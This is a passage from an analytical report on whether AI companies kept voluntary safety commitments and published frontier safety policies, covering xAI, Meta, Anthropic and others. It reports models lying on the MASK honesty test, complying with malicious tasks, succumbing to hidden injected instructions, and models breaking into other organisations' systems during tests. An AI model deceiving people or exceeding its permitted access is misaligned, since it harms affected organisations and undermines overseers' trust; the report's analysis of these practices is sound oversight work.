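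Some companies, including Salesforce and Adobe, also lost points because they gave too little detail. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but did not show that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security. Adobe tested its image generator, Firefly, but did not make clear which risks it had tested for. A company with a small communications team, or with customers who never ask about biological weapons, might score poorly on such indicators even if its tests were adequate.

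Public reporting offers a fairer comparison because the companies had promised to publish. The gap between July and September signers was 15 percentage points, compared with 24 overall. Two September signers, IBM and Nvidia, each met six of the seven reporting indicators, while OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, which signed in July, met five. But five of the seven July signers published safety evaluations of their main models, and none of the eight September signers did.

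Rewards for reporting weaknesses are also hard to keep secret, since outsiders have to know about them to claim them. Among the September signers, only Adobe clearly offered rewards that covered its AI systems. Every July signer met at least one of the two indicators.

The July signers therefore probably did more on some safety practices, and did not just publish more about them. But the scope clause complicates the comparison. Under that clause, a company that released no model better than its previous best after signing did not have to test or report on any model, but the researchers still scored its main model.

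None of this shows that the commitments spread safety practices to the September signers. The study did not measure what companies did before they signed, or score any that never signed. As with Responsible Care, members could do well for reasons other than the programme. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' existing business practices fit the commitments better than the September signers' did.

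Practices could also start with a company that signed late, since a company that is behind on most safety practices may still lead on one that matters to its customers. Adobe scored just 36.7%, but it had founded the Content Authenticity Initiative, a coalition of more than 1,500 members that promotes ways to show where digital content came from.

### Whether companies kept the promises that paid

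If companies mainly kept the commitments that served their business, the commitments would have had little effect where safety conflicted with their business interests. The reporting indicators are the best test of this because they all measure the same kind of action, publishing information about a model.

| What the company reported | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
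| Limitations | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Risks to society | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

A company that reports what its model can do also advertises the model. Listing forbidden uses costs little and may help the company defend itself if a customer misuses the product. Safety tests cost more and can reveal embarrassing results. The pattern is what one would expect if commercial interest mattered. It also seems to have mattered in Responsible Care, whose members prevented accidents but did not cut pollution.

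The other commitments fit this explanation less well. Companies have a strong commercial reason to protect their model weights, since a thief could copy an expensive product, yet the commitment to protect weights had the lowest score. Companies may have been protecting their weights without describing how, because publishing the details could help an attacker. The low score is therefore weak evidence that they neglected security, but each indicator was met by at least one company, which suggests that others could have disclosed more.

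Rewards for reporting faults must be publicized to work, so secrecy cannot explain their low score. They can help companies learn of faults before criminals do, and they cost little compared with developing a model, but eight companies showed no evidence of offering any for their AI systems. Perhaps they did not want to pay people to find faults that would embarrass them. Wang and colleagues also cite Longpre and others, who found that unclear company policies discourage outside testers by making them fear legal action.

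How easy a promise was to keep may matter as much as whether keeping it benefited the company. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's AI testing body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements that let the institute test their models directly. Six of the eight companies whose models made audio or images sat on the steering committee of a coalition that had already developed a technical standard for labelling such content, so they could adopt that standard instead of inventing a method.

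### Promises as a trial run for law

Supporters of voluntary commitments do not necessarily expect them to be enough. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (February 2025), Wildeford argued that it is hard to write good rules for AI because nobody yet understands its harms well and the methods of preventing them are new. A bad law can be difficult to undo and may block something valuable. He thinks US environmental reviews have done this by delaying clean energy projects for years. If companies first try a practice voluntarily, lawmakers can see whether it works before making it compulsory.

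On this view, a practice starts as one company's policy, and other companies then adopt it through agreements with governments. They work out how to implement it, and the law eventually applies it to the rest. Wildeford's example is aviation, where airlines adopted safety standards through their trade associations before US regulators built on them. Courts can also extend a practice to companies that never signed anything, through the standard of reasonable care.

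Wildeford also sees serious weaknesses in this approach. Companies can withdraw their promises when circumstances change, as Google did when it dropped a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Competition rewards companies that spend less on safety. Aviation had decades to turn its practices into rules and could learn from crashes, but AI is changing much faster, and a catastrophe might leave no chance to learn. He concludes that governments should treat commitments as a first step and may need to impose stronger rules sooner than they usually would.

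The White House, which obtained the commitments, saw them in much the same way. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action". President Biden built on them in an October 2023 executive order, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The order required leading developers of powerful AI systems to give the government their safety test results, which went well beyond the promise to "work toward" sharing information.

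This is some evidence that the commitments served as a trial run, but the trial was badly designed. To learn from it, lawmakers would have needed to know which practices companies had tried, what they cost and whether they prevented any harm. The White House set up no system to collect this information. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as keeping them, and suggest that companies report on their progress after six months. Their scores measure which practices companies disclosed, not which ones made models safer.

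### After the change of administration

President Trump cancelled Biden's order on 20 January 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025), this immediately halted the requirement to share safety test results. Sharing them had been voluntary before the order and compulsory for less than 15 months under it. A new president could end the requirement because Congress had not made it law.

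Trump did not cancel the companies' commitments, which were not part of the order. But a promise to a government is weaker if the next government does not care whether companies keep it. Before the inauguration, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that she expected companies to face less federal pressure to act in the public interest. Wang and colleagues' evidence ends three weeks before Trump took office, so it cannot show whether she was right.

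In early 2025, Anthropic removed the commitments from its website, according to the Midas Project, a watchdog group. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company still intended to honour them. By August, Anthropic again included them in a public list of its voluntary commitments. The episode shows that a change to a company's website is poor evidence of a change in its conduct.

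The commitments also have no clear end point. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" took effect, but the text does not specify whether a state law would be enough or who decides. By July 2026, Anthropic had separate documents for complying with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and for its voluntary safety policy. A company could argue that a law like SB 53 replaces some of its 2023 promises, but the promises about researching discrimination and identifying AI-generated images cover quite different issues.

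The Trump administration later developed a voluntary system in which companies could let the government vet their frontier models before release. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would see the framework. Without the text, outsiders cannot score companies against it the way Wang and colleagues scored them against the 2023 commitments.

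## Published safety policies: from Anthropic to Meta and xAI

Frontier safety policies address how dangerous a model must be before its developer holds it back, which the companies that signed the White House commitments never agreed on. A typical policy names the dangerous capabilities that the developer tests for, sets a level of each at which the model would need stronger protection, and commits the developer to some response if that protection isn't ready.

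METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea of published safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Because these policies are public, outsiders can trace their spread between companies more easily than the spread of testing or security practices, which are mostly hidden from them.

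### From one policy to twelve

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, followed Anthropic within eight months. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies then promised to publish safety policies, and four more joined them later. They agreed to assess the risks of their models before release, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. The strongest promise, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The companies were to publish their policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

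| Company | First policy | Months after Anthropic | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 0 | Version 3.4 by November 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | Version 2 by December 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | Version 3.0 by December 2025 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | Updated by July 2026 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | By March 2025 | 18 or fewer | |
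| xAI | Draft by March 2025, final version in August 2025 | 23 for the final version | New versions in December 2025 and June 2026 |

Most of the companies that published late seem to have been trying to meet the summit's deadline. Companies announced over half of the policies in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and METR had listed all twelve companies by March. No other company joined the list during the rest of the year.

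All twelve companies that published policies had signed the Seoul commitments, so 60% of the twenty signatories kept their promise to publish, though some were late. Of the other eight, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing rules without addressing severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six had published nothing of this kind. They included three Chinese companies, the French developer Mistral, and Inflection, which had also scored lowest among the first signatories of the White House commitments. Mistral still had no policy in July 2026, more than two years after promising one.

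The companies that did publish policies were also following an example that kept changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy up to November 2026, including a major revision in February 2026 that weakened its promise to pause. A company that copied the 2023 version would therefore have copied rules that Anthropic no longer follows.

### The "race to the top"

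Anthropic has long argued that a careful developer can start a "race to the top" by building leading models while taking safety seriously, which would pressure rivals to match its safety practices. Customers may prefer the safer product, researchers may choose to work for the safer company, and regulators can point to the company's practices as proof that a precaution is practical. Anthropic often cites its safety policy as an example, since its main competitors later published similar ones.

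Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argues that competitive pressure to become safer does not ensure that every developer is safe enough. He calls this the "adoption problem" and points out that Meta took 17 months to follow Anthropic. He accepts that competition can make models safer in some ways. When a model behaves unreliably, customers complain and the developer hurries to fix it, and once one company finds a solution, its competitors have to find one too. Adler wants companies to compete on safety, but thinks that rules must also raise the minimum standard. As far as he knows, Anthropic has never claimed that competition would be sufficient.

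The dates mostly support Adler. Before the Seoul summit, two companies had followed Anthropic's example, both already among the leaders in AI. The other nine published only after the summit, and more than half of the twelve policies appeared around the time of a deadline that governments had helped to set. Competition alone might eventually have led some of the nine to publish, but there is little sign that it was doing so by May 2024.

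The Seoul commitments may also get too much credit, since companies that already planned to publish a policy had little reason not to sign. The first policies gave governments something to ask for, and the Seoul text closely resembles what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written, with capability thresholds and a promised response to each. Plausibly, careful companies showed what a policy could look like, and governments then persuaded others to write one.

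Competitors can also push the company that started a safety practice to improve it. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised Anthropic for relying on weak evidence when it ruled out that a model could do advanced AI research. He could do so because Anthropic had published a policy that required the assessment.

### What the later policies contain

METR looked for nine elements in each of the twelve policies. The table shows how many policies contained each one in December 2025.

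| Element | Policies | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | |
| Some form of oversight or accountability | 12 | |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 | |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| When and how often to test | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
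| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Bringing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

The last element matters because a model can look harmless if testers don't try hard enough to draw out its abilities. Without that element, a company can run every test its policy promises and still miss a dangerous capability.

Companies were most likely to copy the elements that left them free to decide what to do. Every policy promises safeguards and some kind of oversight, but a third give no conditions for halting development. Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati technology group, published later than the first three companies but also included all nine elements. xAI included six and Cohere four.

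Some companies also used the same format for different risks. Anthropic's policy covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research. Cohere's focused on risks such as malware, illegal discrimination, and insecure computer code. These matter to a company that sells AI to businesses, but testing for them would not show whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. Counting both documents as frontier safety policies therefore makes the practice look more widespread than it is.

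METR recorded only whether each element was present. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored the same twelve companies' policies in more detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

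These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. AI companies are trying to manage dangers that have not yet appeared, whereas airlines have learned from decades of accidents. A fairer standard is what AI companies have already shown to be possible. SaferAI calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the best of the twelve policies on each criterion, which is three times the median company's score.

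The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that combined the best practices would score 75%, but the median company scored 20%. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven companies got no credit for involving internal auditors. Companies could borrow these arrangements from other industries without new research, so technical difficulty doesn't explain why so few did. They may have been reluctant to let anyone hold up a release, although some may have had such arrangements without publishing them.

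The policies also left companies a lot of discretion. Most described important steps, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". No company scored above 25% for saying how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored close to zero for plans to look for dangers they had not already listed.

Several companies also judged their risks relative to their competitors', which SaferAI warns could weaken standards across the industry. For example, Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If another company's model already made the attack possible, Meta could argue that its own added nothing unique. Each company could then use the others' releases to justify its own. Lenox had a similar fear that members of an industry programme could lower the standard of reasonable care by reducing their efforts together.

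### xAI's limit on lying

Most companies described their thresholds in words, but xAI, a late adopter, set a numerical threshold that outsiders could check. Its releases conflicted with that rule.

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report, although it said it had tested the model internally (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Other leading developers normally published such reports, often called system cards or model cards, though sometimes late. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August, the same date as the company's final safety policy.

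That policy, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test with 1,000 questions. MASK first gives the model a reason to lie, then checks what it believes in a separate scenario. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

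The limit was generous, since a model could lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and still pass. The table shows the results xAI reported in its model cards.

| Model | Date of model card | Dishonesty rate | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | No |
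| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |

The first model card to report a result above the limit, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), came six days after the policy. In it, xAI explained that the model was for programming and that it did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant. That is a reasonable argument for a different limit, but the policy made no exception for programming models. xAI also acknowledged in the card that people could use the model for general conversation.

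The next release had a similar problem. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reported that the model lied more often when it answered without reasoning. An explicit instruction to be truthful reduced the rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without, so the version without reasoning would still have failed. The card contradicts itself on whether the released model had the instruction. xAI advised customers who needed truthful answers to turn reasoning on and add the instruction themselves.

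xAI did not mention the 50% limit in either card. It could point out that its policy described thresholds it "may utilize", which left it some freedom. But the policy also called the limit a condition for release, and xAI released both models anyway. By the plain wording of the rule, this was paper adoption.

Later models passed, but the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 came within one percentage point of the 50% limit, even though xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest had reduced its lying. With 1,000 questions, chance could shift the result by about three points in either direction, so the test could not reliably show that the model was below the limit. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a much larger improvement, but xAI had changed the test. The card reuses the 43% xAI had already published for Grok 4, so part of the difference could come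 from the change in the test.

Passing the test might not have made the models much safer. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique published two weeks after the policy, argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a model catastrophically escaping human control. A model that lies under pressure in a short conversation may be no more likely than a truthful one to resist its developers, and a truthful model could still be dangerous. If so, xAI could carry out its policy without achieving the policy's purpose.

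Other results got worse without crossing any limit. On AgentHarm, which asks a model to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 complied 14% of the time and Grok 4.20 complied 30% of the time. On another test, attackers who hid instructions in the material a model was reading succeeded 5% of the time against Grok 4.1 and 33% of the time against Grok 4.20. If xAI ran these tests the same way both times, the newer model was considerably easier to misuse. The company still concluded that Grok 4.20, with its safeguards, posed no significantly greater risk than earlier models.

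xAI had said in August 2025 that it planned to add thresholds based on other tests. It repeated this in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the December update, which kept both existing limits. The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026 and contained neither limit. xAI now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks to be "acceptable", but it does not publish the levels of risk it uses to decide.

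The new policy is more thorough in other respects. It adds large-scale manipulation to the risks that xAI assesses and requires a full risk assessment at least once a year. It also follows the structure of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Dropping its numerical limits made xAI more like its competitors, most of which had never set any. The old limits probably gave the public little protection, but they let outsiders see when xAI had broken its own rule. Outsiders can no longer do that, which makes the change a fairly clear case of hollowing out.

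In February 2026, SpaceX announced that it was acquiring xAI, and at least eleven engineers and two co-founders said they were leaving. *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reports that a former employee told The Verge that Musk was actively trying to make Grok "more unhinged". This is one person's account, and former employees may have grievances. The legal entity, XAI LLC, now trades as SpaceXAI and still publishes model cards. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* still includes a version of the MASK test, which measures dishonesty, although the company has stopped promising to act on the result. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) notes that the company corrected its MASK results five days after the card's original date.

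Safety practices have spread to xAI more successfully in testing. xAI uses a test from Anthropic to measure whether Grok gives in to a user's mistaken suggestions, and one from OpenAI to measure whether it can manipulate another model. For Grok 4.20, xAI also built an automated audit based on Petri, a tool Anthropic published, and used methods similar to OpenAI's to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Outside testers got access to an early version.

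Using a competitor's free test saves xAI from designing its own, and the results can help it improve its product. A limit on releases can only delay its products and reduce its sales. Responsible Care's members similarly prevented accidents, which were expensive for them, but did not cut emissions more than other companies did.

### Meta's later start

Meta signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and published its policy nine months later. The first version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It described ways each could lead to a catastrophe, such as a small group with modest skills learning to carry out complex laboratory work. Meta sorted models by how much they would help someone cause such a catastrophe. If a model reached the "critical" level and Meta could not reduce the risk, the company said it would stop developing the model.

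By the summer of 2026, Meta had added provisions on losing control of AI systems, was doing more internal and external testing, and was offering rewards to outsiders who found faults related to catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The seven outside experts who graded nine developers for the index praised Meta's careful analysis of potential threats but thought its precautions against chemical and biological risks were inadequate.

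They also found that Meta had retreated from its commitment to pause. Its updated policy did not disclose its thresholds and gave the company's board no power over releases. The policy became more detailed, but a reader who judged it by its length or the number of risks it covered would miss that its most demanding promise, the commitment to pause, had become weaker.

Meta's conduct in other areas makes it harder to call the company careful. The experts thought its written whistleblower protections were reasonable, but criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against someone. They also cited a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety on its services. Both problems are reasons not to assume that Meta follows its written rules when they become inconvenient, though neither shows that it ignores its frontier safety policy.

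Meta is still the better example of a late adopter catching up. It started with a fuller policy than xAI's and had extended it by 2026, whereas xAI removed the most specific part of its own. It is harder to say why Meta did so, because it had competitors' policies to copy, a promise to governments to keep and new laws to prepare for at about the same time.

### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes its index about twice a year. The July 2026 edition used 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and safety policies. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company 35 questions. Each expert graded the areas closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then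 averaged the area grades to get an overall score.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | Safety policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
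| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

The text of the index also gives OpenAI's overall grade as C+, but its score is just below the 2.3 that this grade requires.

Among the five companies that had published a policy, those that first published earlier have better grades for their policies. Anthropic published first and has the best grade, followed in both respects by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Early publishers have had more time to improve their policies, but they may also have published early because they were already more careful. Five companies are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

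Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the two editions, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta improved less than its change in rank suggests. In December, both companies had a D, which covers scores from 1.0 to just under 1.3, so less than 0.3 points separated fourth place from sixth. If the institute used the same boundaries in both editions, Meta's score rose by at most 0.32 points, and perhaps by much less. xAI's score fell by at least 0.35 points.

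The index gives little evidence that less careful companies are catching up. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta got a better grade, while four got a worse one. Some of the decline may come from changes to the index, since the institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. The incidents indicator probably hurt xAI, which the experts criticised for sexualised images that users made with Grok.

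The index has other weaknesses as a measure of conduct. The institute cannot check most of what companies publish or tell it, and it has to leave out important practices, such as protecting model weights, because companies disclose very little about them. A secretive company can therefore get a lower grade than an open one that takes fewer precautions.

Answering the institute's questions may also raise a company's ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, and they took the top five places. xAI had replied for every earlier edition but not for this one. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but replying also counts as an indicator in itself and gives the experts evidence they lack for other companies.

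The institute's own views affect what it measures. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could test its models rigorously and still reject the ban, so this indicator measures agreement with a campaign more than it measures safety. Some of the experts also lead campaigning organisations.

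These limits matter most for small differences, such as the 0.01 points between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The large gap between the top three companies and the rest is more credible. Anthropic also came first in SaferAI's separate scoring of the policies. The two assessments are not fully independent, though, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety policies.

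### Disclosing break-ins

In the summer of 2026, several companies acknowledged that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September, and explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. CNN reported a similar case at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported one at Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Meta and Google confirmed the incidents.

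More companies therefore acknowledged such incidents within a few weeks, but how much Anthropic influenced the others is uncertain. Its disclosures may have prompted Meta and Google to check their own tests, or reporters to ask about those tests. The organisations whose systems the models entered might also have noticed and gone public, which would have given any of the three companies a reason to disclose first.

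## Anthropic's policy changes of 2026 and its rivals' responses

A less careful developer can also weaken a careful one's safety practices. If customers buy from whichever company has the most capable model, a company that delays its model until the safeguards are ready may lose business to one that does not wait. In February 2026, Anthropic gave a version of this argument as its main reason for rewriting its safety policy, which many other developers had used as a template.

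### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

The 2023 policy defined "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), which set out the protections a model would need once it reached a certain capability. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* quotes the company describing the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

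The promise always had an exception, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception, allowing itself to lower its protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also relaxed some smaller rules before 2026. In May 2025, for example, it dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security, the level it was then preparing to use, withstand sophisticated insiders.

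Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went much further, separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 | Depends on competitors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required protections are not ready | Delay only in two situations | Yes |
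| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | At least as strong as ASL-3 | No |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a later threshold | Recommended for the industry | Yes |
| Reports on overall risk | None | Every three to six months | No |
| Safety goals | No public list | Public list, not binding | No |
| A competitor's better safeguard | No rule | "Significant effort" to match it if the cost is similar | Yes |

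In the first situation, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay and make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second situation, every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument of its own, and Anthropic must match their level of protection before going ahead.

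"Highly capable" is a demanding standard, which for now means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. An earlier version of the policy set a lower threshold, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company had promised to explain, when a model reached that threshold, how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, but it no longer makes that promise.

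The new reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which is an improvement because a model can be dangerous before its release. Anthropic must also state in them whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. But outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

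Anthropic later strengthened some of this. In April 2026, it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. It also announced that it had met two of its safety goals, one of which was to launch ambitious research projects on security. The July version of its policy still included the commitments that depend on competitors.

Anthropic hollowed out its policy by dropping the promise to pause, which was the policy's most demanding. Unlike xAI when it dropped its limit on lying, Anthropic explained the change at length and added new duties. It also kept its existing protections, so the revision weakened promises about future models more than it changed current practice.

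### Whether a lone pause would make things worse

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company could not make promises on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

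Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave a second reason. Under the old rules, finding that a model had reached a threshold could force an expensive slowdown. He wrote that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. He also stressed in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his account of the change, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy if other developers did not adopt similar commitments.

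His point about pressure is persuasive because it applies to any rule that penalizes a company for disclosing bad news about itself. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can admit that a model is dangerous without having to stop work. The drawback is that it can then continue despite the danger. Williams and Freund doubt that publishing a worrying report would alarm the public and governments as much as a pause would. They still prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would probably break.

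The argument about pace is correct in some circumstances. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slowing down reduces the danger only if the leading company does it. Anthropic's first condition for a delay, a "significant lead", follows the same logic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a few months is not a significant lead, the company in front will hardly ever have to wait.

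The length of a pause matters too. OpenAI halted development of its models twice between July and September 2026 and is still one of the three leading developers, so a pause of a few weeks evidently need not be ruinous. But Anthropic's old policy could have required a pause until the company could keep its models safe from the most capable states. Karnofsky believes that no one can yet achieve the highest level of such security, so that pause would have had no foreseeable end.

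Anthropic changed its policy because it expected competitors to force a choice between safety and keeping up, but it also concedes in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen".

The same week, a competitor also took up military work that Anthropic had restricted. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that Anthropic had refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using them, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. But Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts, so customers may sometimes reward a company for keeping its restrictions.

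### Whether a conditional promise can influence rivals

Critics object that a company can hardly lead others by promising to act only if they do. A reply to Karnofsky's post called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive" and argued that the old text clearly read as unconditional. Karnofsky is right that the exception existed, but Williams and Freund observe that many readers thought the pause was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

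Williams and Freund also identify a change in the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong protections and could weaken them if competitors had none. It now begins with weaker protections and strengthens them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The two rules could produce the same result if every developer knew exactly what the others were doing, but when the evidence is unclear, only the old rule keeps the stronger protections in place.

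That evidence will often be unclear. Gallagher describes how Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 in February 2026. Google said its safety tests of an older model covered the update, but a week later it released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the update had apparently been using. If outsiders can't tell which model they are using, a competitor will struggle to judge how well Google has protected that model.

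The promise to match a competitor's better safeguards is more useful. If two companies make that promise and one improves its safeguards, the other should follow. But the promise does not require either to improve first, and Anthropic's version does not require the company to delay a model while it catches up.

A company that makes only a conditional promise can still set an example through its conduct. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way this happens. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since developers compete hard for researchers, but he does not name the practices or the companies.

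Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that job applicants may tell Anthropic what they think it wants to hear, giving its competitors a false idea of what attracts staff. His larger objection is that Anthropic encourages others to race towards more powerful AI while also encouraging them to be safer. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that a company can influence others from behind, though less strongly. The second concession weakens the case that Anthropic must stay in front to do any good.

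Williams and Freund warned in early 2026 that other companies might use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. By July, Meta had retreated from its promise to pause and xAI had dropped its numerical limits. The timing fits their warning, but neither company is known to have cited Anthropic. xAI had also been breaking its own limit since August 2025.

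### When several companies make exceptions for rivals

Two of Anthropic's main competitors had already made some of their commitments conditional. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 presented some protections as recommendations for the industry, and said that Google DeepMind's adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published a year later, makes much the same distinction between the company's own commitments and its recommendations for the industry.

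OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

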